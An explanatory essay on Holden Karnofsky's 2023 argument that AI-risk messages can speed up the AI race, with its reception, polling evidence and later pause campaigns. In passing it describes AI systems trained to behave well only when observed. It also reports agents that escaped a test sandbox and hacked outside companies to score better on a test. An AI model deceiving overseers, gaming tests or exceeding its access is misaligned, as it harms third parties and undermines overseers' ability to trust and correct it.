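# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 warning that AI-risk messages could speed up the AI race

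## What Karnofsky wrote in January 2023

*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* is a blog post about how to talk about the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published it on 25 January 2023. He wanted more people to spread the word, both to friends and to large audiences. But he warned that some accurate messages could make the danger worse. Someone who learns that AI will be hugely powerful, but not why rushing it is dangerous, may conclude that the right response is to build it first.

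Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, mostly in global health, and then Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which takes more risks with its grants. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. When Open Philanthropy split its leadership in 2021, Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep the work on AI, pandemics and the long-run future. In a February 2023 Cold Takes post, *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, he disclosed that his wife worked at the AI company Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. These ties probably gave him some inside knowledge and some conflict of interest.

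Cold Takes is his personal blog, best known for a series of 2021 posts that he summarized in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argued that AI could automate scientific and technological research, which would speed up progress enormously, and that this could happen within the lifetimes of people now alive. He called such a system PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is one form of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. In *Call to Vigilance*, the last piece of the series, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

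Karnofsky's post on spreading messages does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, on 30 November 2022. The omission may only reflect when he wrote the post. On the Cold Takes page *About (+highlights)*, he says he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them, so he may well have drafted his advice before many of his readers had tried a chatbot.

### The caution frame and the competition frame

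The warning depends on a distinction between two ways of thinking about what to do if transformative AI is coming. Karnofsky drew it on 14 September 2021, in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*

In the caution frame, the main danger is a rushed race that leaves everyone worse off. The race could produce misaligned AI, which pursues goals its builders did not intend, possibly against all humans. Or AI could do as its owners wish while countries and coalitions use it to scramble for power, go to war, or lock in their own values for good. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst of these outcomes and the scramble for power as the next worst. He considered negotiated agreements between countries better, and thought the best outcome was enough coordination to delay irreversible steps while people worked out what kind of future they wanted.

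Someone who thinks this way will want to build trust between the major powers, perhaps with an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of military conflict. The same person will discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research and ask AI companies to think hard before they publish a result or scale it up.

In the competition frame, the most important question is which country, company or group builds powerful AI first, because whoever leads will make many of the big decisions. So it matters whether the leader understands the risks and whether it is an authoritarian government. People who feel able to judge this might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up the companies whose leaders they trust.

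So the same act can look good in one frame and harmful in the other. For example, a democratic government that doubles its spending on AI research helps if the worry is that a dictatorship will develop powerful AI first, but does harm if the worry is that everyone is moving too fast.

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to avoid building misaligned AI. If it is very hard, winning the race does little good for anyone, since the winner's AI may turn against the winner. If it is easy, whoever first builds powerful AI will probably be able to use it as they like, so it matters a great deal who gets there first. Karnofsky found no consensus on this even among specialists. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that misalignment would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

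In the 2021 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames" and admitted that he was unsure which was more useful. He also allowed that they can overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to gain a lead big enough to slow down later. But he expected people to overrate competition, for reasons he thought poor. He argued that helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than helping everybody avoid an impersonal disaster, and that people are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favored company or country is also exciting and often lucrative, while holding back is neither. Finally, he thought it easier to fear falling behind a rival than to fear misaligned AI, which sounds like something out of *The Terminator*.

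### How a warning can backfire

The 2023 post illustrates that expectation with a story. You want a friend to care about AI risk, so you need to tell him that (a) AI could be very powerful within our lifetimes, and (b) building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. You start with (a), because he won't care about (b) until he believes some version of (a). But (a) is also easier to understand. He accepts it, and before you have got (b) across, he says that people or countries he likes must build it first and starts helping them do so as fast as possible.

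Nobody in this story lies, and the friend's conclusion is reasonable given what he has taken in. Checking that every sentence is true therefore doesn't help a communicator, because the harm comes from people taking in one idea before the other, and they may never take in the second.

Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen "in multiple significant instances", and added that he should not give specific examples. His position at Open Philanthropy and his years on OpenAI's board make it plausible that he saw such cases firsthand, but outsiders cannot check whether they fit his account or whether the people involved would have rushed ahead anyway.

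Karnofsky worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security communities. He saw governmental culture as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten every country at once, citing the weak attention to pandemics as an example. An official who hears that AI is dangerous may therefore respond that his own side should build it first. In a footnote, Karnofsky recommended two works, *Killer Apps* and *Technology Roulette*, which try to persuade policymakers that superiority is not the same as security.

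He returned to the point within weeks, in the Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century* (24 February 2023). He called governments "far too oriented toward the competition frame" and advised them against premature action, including more research on making AI capable. He was also nervous because asking a government to do something sensible about AI raises AI's profile relative to other issues, and even a very influential person can hardly predict what the government will then do. He still wanted governments to hire knowledgeable people, fund AI safety research and monitor other countries' progress in AI capabilities, partly so that they would not race out of mistaken fear.

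Karnofsky drew on the friend's mistake to identify two kinds of message that he did not want people to spread, or at least had mixed feelings about, without an explanation of why rushing is dangerous. One kind stresses only that powerful AI is important and may come soon. The other stresses that AI could be dangerous to the world, but makes little effort to explain how, or focuses on the risks that are easiest to understand. A vague warning has nearly the same fault as a boast about AI, because calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful.

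Karnofsky also worried that vague warnings could leave people too easily reassured years later. People who were alarmed but had only a shallow idea of the danger might see one problem fixed, decide that the whole risk was less serious than they had thought, and call for full speed ahead.

The Cold Takes post on AI companies applies the same thinking to product launches and research papers. Some people argued that hype was useful because it showed society what was coming. Karnofsky replied that it gave a skewed picture, because people conclude from impressive demonstrations that AI is powerful and scary and that people like them should be the ones to build it. He preferred that companies release fewer flashy demos, though he called this his best guess and said the matter wasn't clear-cut.

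### What he wanted people to explain instead

Most of the January post is about what people should say. Karnofsky listed six messages, and he chose several because they correct the friend's mistake or guard against false reassurance.

The most direct fix is to explain that misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, including the people who built it. If the winner of the race may lose control of its AI, there is a case for moving slowly and working together. Films have made the idea familiar, and Karnofsky thought many people balk at it because it feels like science fiction. He therefore asked for explanations of how training could leave an AI system with dangerous goals or deceptive habits. Without them, he feared, the concern sounds like "lazy anthropomorphism".

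He also wanted people to understand that AI systems could behave deceptively, so evidence of their safety might be misleading. He was very worried about a scenario in which alarming incidents occur and concern grows. Companies then train their systems to stop misbehaving, the incidents become rarer, and people come to believe the problem is solved. But the training has actually taught the AI to behave well whenever someone might notice, and to cause trouble only when it can get away with it or can overpower humans altogether. He thought existing systems did not really do this at the time, which made the concern hard to get across.

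He had four comparisons for why a reassuring test may not settle the matter:

- An AI system may be hiding what it does, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping.
- It may behave well only while humans hold the power, like the daughters of King Lear before he gave up his throne.
- Today's systems may be too limited to show the behavior that matters, so that studying them is like studying human medicine only in mice.
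- Later systems may be so far beyond humans that meeting them is more like first contact with extraterrestrials.

Another message is that AI projects should show that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it. Standards for showing this were at an early stage, but Karnofsky expected the amount of pressure on companies to meet them to matter a lot, and he thought it was not too early to start building that pressure. He imagined that companies would first make public commitments, newer companies would follow because refusing would put off employees and investors, and governments would eventually write the same principles into regulations and treaties.

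He also wanted more prestige for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most readers could not do this research themselves, he wrote, but they could help spread the view that people who can do it should. He noted that science already has a good reputation, but he wished people would distinguish more sharply between especially dangerous and especially beneficial science.

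Karnofsky also discussed a less catchy message, that companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways. He wrote that it made him "sweat" to meet people at AI companies who thought commercial success and the good of humanity were roughly the same goal. A standard company exists to benefit its shareholders, so he wanted AI companies to adopt a different structure, such as a public benefit corporation, before the stakes became high. He did not treat misalignment as the only concern, and wrote that AI projects had to balance caution and competition.

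The last message is that we are not ready for this. Karnofsky thought that we should, by default, slow everything down if that were possible. Failing that, he hoped for a more careful and humble attitude. He suggested, without much confidence, that realistic descriptions of the world after an AI-driven explosion in science might help, because that world's strangeness could make people less keen to hurry toward it.

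### His advice, and his own precautions

Karnofsky wanted communicators to leave their listeners able to hold a reasonable position "in a detailed back-and-forth", not just agree that AI safety is important. He therefore favored sustained contact with people who already know and follow the speaker over "viral blasts", though he made an exception for anyone skilled enough to spread subtle ideas that way. He recommended concrete examples and simple analogies that preserve the key point. He thought slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good, if only because people would come to associate important ideas with being annoying.

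Karnofsky's own series was open to the same charge, since it had told a wide audience that AI could be a huge deal, and soon. In a footnote, he said that he had seen the problem and taken precautions, though he did not claim to have got every tradeoff right. He chose a title about a century because he expected that time frame to excite the wrong people less. He raised misaligned AI in two pieces before discussing how soon transformative AI might come, and he wrote at length about the danger of overrating competition. He ended with *Call to Vigilance*, which asked convinced readers not to rush to "do something" but to take the steps that seemed safely good and prepare for later ones. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject with more care.

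Karnofsky still did not recommend silence. He rejected the view that efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI. He argued in another footnote that without those efforts, the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but it would have almost no awareness of the major risks and no community of people working on them, which seemed worse to him on balance. He understood the temptation to discuss AI only with close acquaintances, but thought "we can do better."

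### Reception on the Effective Altruism Forum

Karnofsky also posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Lizka, who made the final decisions on which posts the forum featured, chose it on 28 January and endorsed its central claim, because Lizka had also seen people accidentally spread the idea that AI will be powerful. Lizka questioned only his dislike of "hyper-simplified messages". Lizka agreed that dumbing a message down is risky, but thought that shortening it and making its technical points accessible was different and could be very useful, because anyone can enjoy a demonstration of a new AI system, while far fewer people can follow the argument for why progress might be dangerous. The distinction is fair, and Karnofsky's own request for simple analogies suggests that he would accept it.

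Henry Howard did not think the post belonged on the front page. Howard found its tone too self-assured, even "cultish", could find only two messages in it, and objected that it relied on five or ten other posts, which relied on others in turn. The complaint about the messages is hard to accept, since the post lists six under their own headings. The objection about prerequisites is stronger, because the post is a guide to explaining things to outsiders.

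Another commenter, Peter Slattery, had been posting about AI risk on LinkedIn. He no longer thought such posts were likely to alert readers to AI's potential and lead them to speed up its development, because everyone there was already seeing so much about ChatGPT. A commenter called Ardenlk warned that detailed accounts of how AI might go wrong could mislead people into taking one possible mechanism for the whole danger and relaxing once it was fixed.

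Karnofsky answered almost two months later. On 18 March he agreed with Ardenlk, and on 21 March he conceded that he had put off responding to comments for too long. He replied to the complaint about prerequisites that the piece did require a lot of background, and that he had tried to make this easier with short summaries that readers could expand on the page.

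## Why a warning about AI might speed up the race

Karnofsky told his warning as a story about one friend. As a general argument, it has four premises:

1. People must accept that AI will be powerful before they care that it is dangerous.
2. The claim about power is easier to grasp, so some people absorb only that.
3. Those people conclude that their own side should build it first.
4. Some of them are able to speed up development.

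If all four are true, some messages about AI increase racing, in which people develop AI faster or less carefully to get ahead of rivals or keep up with them. Some critics go further and say that raising awareness of AI risk has done more harm than good overall. They would also have to show that the racing would not have happened without the warnings, and that its harm outweighs any good the warnings did. Karnofsky agreed that some messages increase racing but rejected the critics' broader claim.

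### How a few listeners can outweigh the rest

Suppose 1,000 people hear a warning about AI (the numbers are invented). 990 of them become more cautious, and through their votes, jobs and conversations, each delays transformative AI by a tenth of a day, or 99 days in total. The other ten decide to race. Nine of them have little power, and each brings transformative AI forward by one day. The tenth starts a well-funded company and brings it forward by 180 days. Transformative AI then arrives 90 days sooner than it would have without the warning, even though 99% of the audience reacted as the speaker hoped. Without that founder, the warning would have delayed it by 90 days.

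Influential listeners can also promote caution. If one of the 990 is an official whose safety rules cause a further delay of 180 days, the net delay is again about 90 days. So a speaker needs to know who in the audience has power, and a poll in which most people react well can't show the warning's overall effect. Days are also a crude measure, since a race can make companies less careful without changing the date.

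### Do people miss the danger?

Americans already expected powerful AI well before ChatGPT, and many feared it. In January 2019, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of American attitudes for GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. The polling firm YouGov conducted the interviews, and the final sample was 2,000 people (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *Appendix A*). The median respondent saw a 54% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2028 (*Executive summary*). Zhang and Dafoe defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

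Yet in the full results in GovAI's *Appendix B*, only 31% of respondents supported developing such machines, while 27% opposed it. About 34% expected the result to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 27% expected it to be good. This is evidence against the idea that people generally recognize AI's power but miss its danger. But the answers don't show which dangers people had in mind, and Karnofsky worried that they would overlook misaligned AI.

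Explaining the danger doesn't always change people's minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short texts on AI safety, including an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This is discouraging for Karnofsky's remedy, because experts are among the people most able to speed up AI.

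### Does fear make people want to race?

Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment on the arms race between the United States and China. Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning and both countries were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one further message:

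- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official warns that China is on a path to "getting there first".
- **War risks:** The two countries may race to deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or cannot control, which could cause catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
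- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking on how AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, or do great good if people manage it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

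| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (510 people) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist (505) | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks (493) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (492) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect, and only on support for military investment. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% fall in agreement, which is not a fall of 27 percentage points. The share who agreed fell by three points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), the average answer fell from about 0.6 to 0.4.

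A warning about losing control of AI slightly reduced support for racing, as Karnofsky would hope. But support did not fall in the common-humanity group, which read the same warning, so the effect may have come from Musk's words or from chance. The control group had also read about an arms race, which may be why the nationalist message did not increase support for racing. It also means the experiment can't show what happens when people first learn that a rival is competing with them.

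Other surveys suggest that a rival does increase support for AI weapons. When Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if people thought another country was building them, as Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons that would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, against 41% for offensive weapons with no such advantage. Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing them. In both studies, though, people were reacting to a rival's weapons, not to a warning about AI.

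A survey reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is more relevant to the worry about warnings. It covered 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that some respondents think of the risks in terms of "strategic necessity". This was a correlation, so it doesn't prove that fear caused the support. For example, people who follow news of wars may be both more afraid of AI and more convinced that their country's army needs it.

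In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were also more supportive of regulation. Someone who is afraid of AI may want protection both from the technology and from rivals who have it. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents didn't treat these aims as opposites, since their answers on military investment and on cooperation with China were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

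Answers to more general poll questions about the race depend on whether the question mentions a downside. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT gave higher ratings but were no more worried about China taking the lead. This partly fits Karnofsky's fear, although using a chatbot is very different from hearing a warning about AI.

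Many voters choose safety over keeping the US lead in AI when they have to pick one. In a survey of 2,702 registered voters reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. The institute campaigns on AI policy, but support in its polling stayed at 59% or above across eight wordings.

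These results don't support the idea that a typical citizen who hears about AI will demand a race. But they are weak evidence about officials, who were Karnofsky's main worry, because a random sample of 2,000 people includes few officials, if any. Officials may also see secret intelligence, and their superiors may blame them if a rival gets ahead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a gap between how people in power approach the AI race and how voters feel about it. Researchers surveyed national security practitioners directly for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), because what decision-makers believe about AI matters as much as what it can do. An experiment comparing practitioners who were given Karnofsky's preferred explanation with similar practitioners who were told only that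 AI is powerful would be far more informative than another public poll.

### The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

The history of two leading AI companies suggests that warnings do reach people who can speed AI up. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the strongest version of this charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the magazine *Palladium*. He uses "doomers", a name he admits is rude, for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. He argues that they convinced software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and so inspired the companies that doomers now fear.

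Much of his case concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI smarter than humans would probably wipe out humanity unless its builders first learned to align it. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes how Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had donated to Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement around Yudkowsky, also invested early.

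OpenAI's founders also knew the warnings. In 2015 Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In May he told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

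Musk kept warning about AI while he funded work on it. In July 2017 he urged American governors to regulate AI, according to Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. Less than a week earlier, Sutskever had emailed him that the world was unprepared for what AI would be able to do, and had set out a plan for OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

In early February 2023, little more than a week after Karnofsky published his post, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Altman also thinks Yudkowsky deserves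 a Nobel Prize. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was well placed to know why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI.

Landau-Taylor says the outcome was predictable. He says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. Both agreed that it might, he says, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects the same mistake with the American government, which he thinks will respond to warnings by developing military AI. This is one critic's memory of conversations twelve years earlier, but the connections he describes between the movement and the companies are hard to dismiss.

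These cases also raise a problem for Karnofsky's remedy. The friend in his story races because he understands that AI is powerful but not that it could turn on its builders. Altman and Musk knew about that danger. So did Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, who said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. They could accept the danger and still think that someone would build AI anyway, and that they would do it more responsibly than others. If so, a fuller explanation of the danger would not have stopped them, and might have made the work seem more urgent. They may never have felt the danger as strongly as they described it, or ambition may have mattered more to them, but then too a better explanation would probably have made little difference.

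### When rushing is a mistake

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, challenged the founders' reasoning in a 2023 essay for TIME. She argued that in an ordinary arms race, a country that stops building weapons while its rival continues will lose. But the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be a bad choice even for someone purely self-interested. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and he trusts himself to do it more safely than Bob.

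Grace's argument depends partly on how much danger extra speed adds and how bad it is to come second. In another invented example, a company values winning the race safely at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, its rival wins, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it races, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%, but the company has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

If the company values a safe win by its rival at 80, holding back is worth 64 on average (80% of 80) and racing is worth 54 (60% of 90, the average of 100 and 80), so it should hold back. If it values the rival's win at only 40, holding back is worth 32 and racing is worth 42, so it should race. With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when the company values the rival's win at 60.

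A founder who understands the danger may still race if he thinks his rivals are reckless or malicious, because he will see second place as a disaster. Grace pointed out that it may not matter much to most people if Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. She also thought people were too quick to assume they were trapped in a race, since companies and countries can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them. Explaining to founders that AI could destroy its builders may therefore not be enough to slow them down unless they have some reason to believe their rivals will slow down too.

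### What if nobody had warned anyone?

One reply to Landau-Taylor is that companies would have raced anyway, because AI was going to be so profitable. He partly supports this himself when he writes that he and others had imagined a contest between nations like the space race, but instead got "profit-driven competition between different American companies". Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and Google had ample commercial reasons to develop it. But Google had given the public only limited access to its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI probably made the race happen sooner, even if it didn't cause it.

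The rivalry between the United States and China had other sources. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a national AI plan. It adds that some people who promote the idea of a race want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. They would have had these motives even if nobody had warned about misaligned AI.

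Karnofsky's other reply, that a world without the warnings would have almost no community working on the risks, is harder to weigh. In the January 2023 post on Cold Takes, he promised to explain later how a decent-sized community could help. But that community has also helped AI companies. Landau-Taylor points out that its leaders invited the companies to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences from 2015, and that a substantial share of the companies' best researchers came from the community. Some of those researchers worked on making AI safer, and their employers used their findings to build better products.

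## Public campaigning after ChatGPT and how governments responded

Two months after Karnofsky asked for careful explanations, campaigners warned the general public about AI risk. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a halt if the labs refused. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

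The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) does fairly well against Karnofsky's lists. It described an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could understand or control, which warns developers about their own AI and criticizes racing directly. It also asked labs to make sure that powerful systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is close to Karnofsky's request that AI projects demonstrate safety before deployment. But it didn't explain how training might produce an AI with dangerous goals, and it put loss of control last in a list of worries that began with propaganda and lost jobs. Propaganda and lost jobs are easier to grasp, and neither gives a company much reason to fear its own AI.

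No lab paused. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about much else could sign it, but it is also a clear example of the vague warnings that Karnofsky had doubts about. Although extinction would include the people building AI, the comparison with nuclear war may make readers think of a weapon, and governments tend to want the weapons their rivals have.

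Other campaigners asked for more than the pause letter did. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands that spring to organize street protests and press for an international treaty. Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that everyone on Earth would die if companies built superhuman AI under present conditions, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. His institute, MIRI, had mostly done research, but in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication.

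In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title corrects the mistake Karnofsky's friend makes, because nobody wins the race if everyone dies. It is as short as a slogan, which supports Lizka's view that a brief message can keep the essential point. Few people will believe the claim from the title alone, so Yudkowsky and Soares explain at length that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and that these systems may end up with goals nobody chose.

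The campaigns differed widely, and the bluntest came closest to conveying what Karnofsky wanted people to understand about AI builders, although he disliked blunt slogans.

### The dispute over bluntness

Some campaigners thought caution about public messages had become a problem. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe accused the AI safety community of hiding its real views. They had met many people who privately wanted progress toward AGI to stop but considered this infeasible. These people advocated something milder in public and didn't mention that they wanted a stop, so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even if every sentence was true, because it predictably left others with false beliefs.

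They also thought it was bad strategy. Politicians and investors told them that they were a minority, and that most of the safety community believed there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful AI. Each person who stayed quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. Leahy and Gabe wanted Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, to say publicly that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that if it didn't, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

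Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two good objections. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is what could pass. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy believed the proposed statement, because if they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were treating disagreement as deceit. But a third commenter was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had published no update on its estimates of AI risk, which would have helped settle the question.

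Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 is a better example of what Leahy and Gabe had in mind. A senator quoted Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world", which was vaguer than his 2015 warning.

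The charge doesn't fit Karnofsky's January 2023 post, where he openly said he wanted to slow everything down. He worried that listeners would miss the danger, while Leahy and Gabe worried that experts understate it. A frank estimate of the chance that everyone dies helps with both problems, though it needs an explanation to be believable.

By September 2026 some people inside the companies were speaking this way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

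### Could a pause make racing worse?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023) that even people who fully understand the danger may support a policy that backfires. She expected that any pause governments actually adopted would be partial, because each country could gain so much by staying out or cheating. Governments outside the pause would then court investment and try to get ahead. The least careful researchers would work for labs in those countries, perhaps remotely. As those countries caught up, the ones that had paused would come under pressure to resume development.

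Belrose also thought a pause would damage safety research. Researchers improve AI systems by testing them and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in 20. Developers could use all the added computing power at once when the pause ended, so AI might become much more capable in one jump, with little time to find and fix its faults.

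The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", not a partial one. Belrose had already answered this kind of objection, arguing that advocates should judge the policy they are likely to get, not the ideal one. That is reasonable, but she also opposed a worldwide pause because she thought the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

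Later events undercut some of her optimism. She wrote that researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well" and that alignment research was making great strides. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. But nobody could have learned this from studying GPT-4, which supports her point that researchers need stronger models. Her predictions about rival countries are untested because no country has paused.

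A writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence, who would have liked to slow AI down immediately, worried about a smaller version of the problem. In March 2023 OpenAI may have been the only lab able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months. If it paused for those six months while others caught up, it might feel more pressure to rush afterward. The writer preferred safety audits that would apply to every company.

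According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone in a 2023 debate about an AI pause, which included Belrose's essay, thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. Explaining misaligned AI better is therefore not enough to show people which policy to support.

### A warning that called for a race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would soon follow. He thought superintelligence could go badly wrong and that the United States had to build it first.

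Aschenbrenner saw no contradiction, because he thought a lead would make AI development safer. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a country two months ahead of China would have no time for caution, while a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months to check that its AI was under control. He considered a safety treaty "fanciful", since any government that took AGI seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by breaking the agreement.

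In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He said his main claim was a prediction, but he also argued that government control was "the only sane" option. He wanted much tighter security against Chinese spies, an alliance of democracies, and eventually an American-led system to stop other countries from building dangerous AI.

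Aschenbrenner had clearly understood that AI could threaten its builders, and his plan was the mixture of caution and competition that Karnofsky had allowed for in 2021. But his readers could still overlook that threat, as the friend had. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he feared that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

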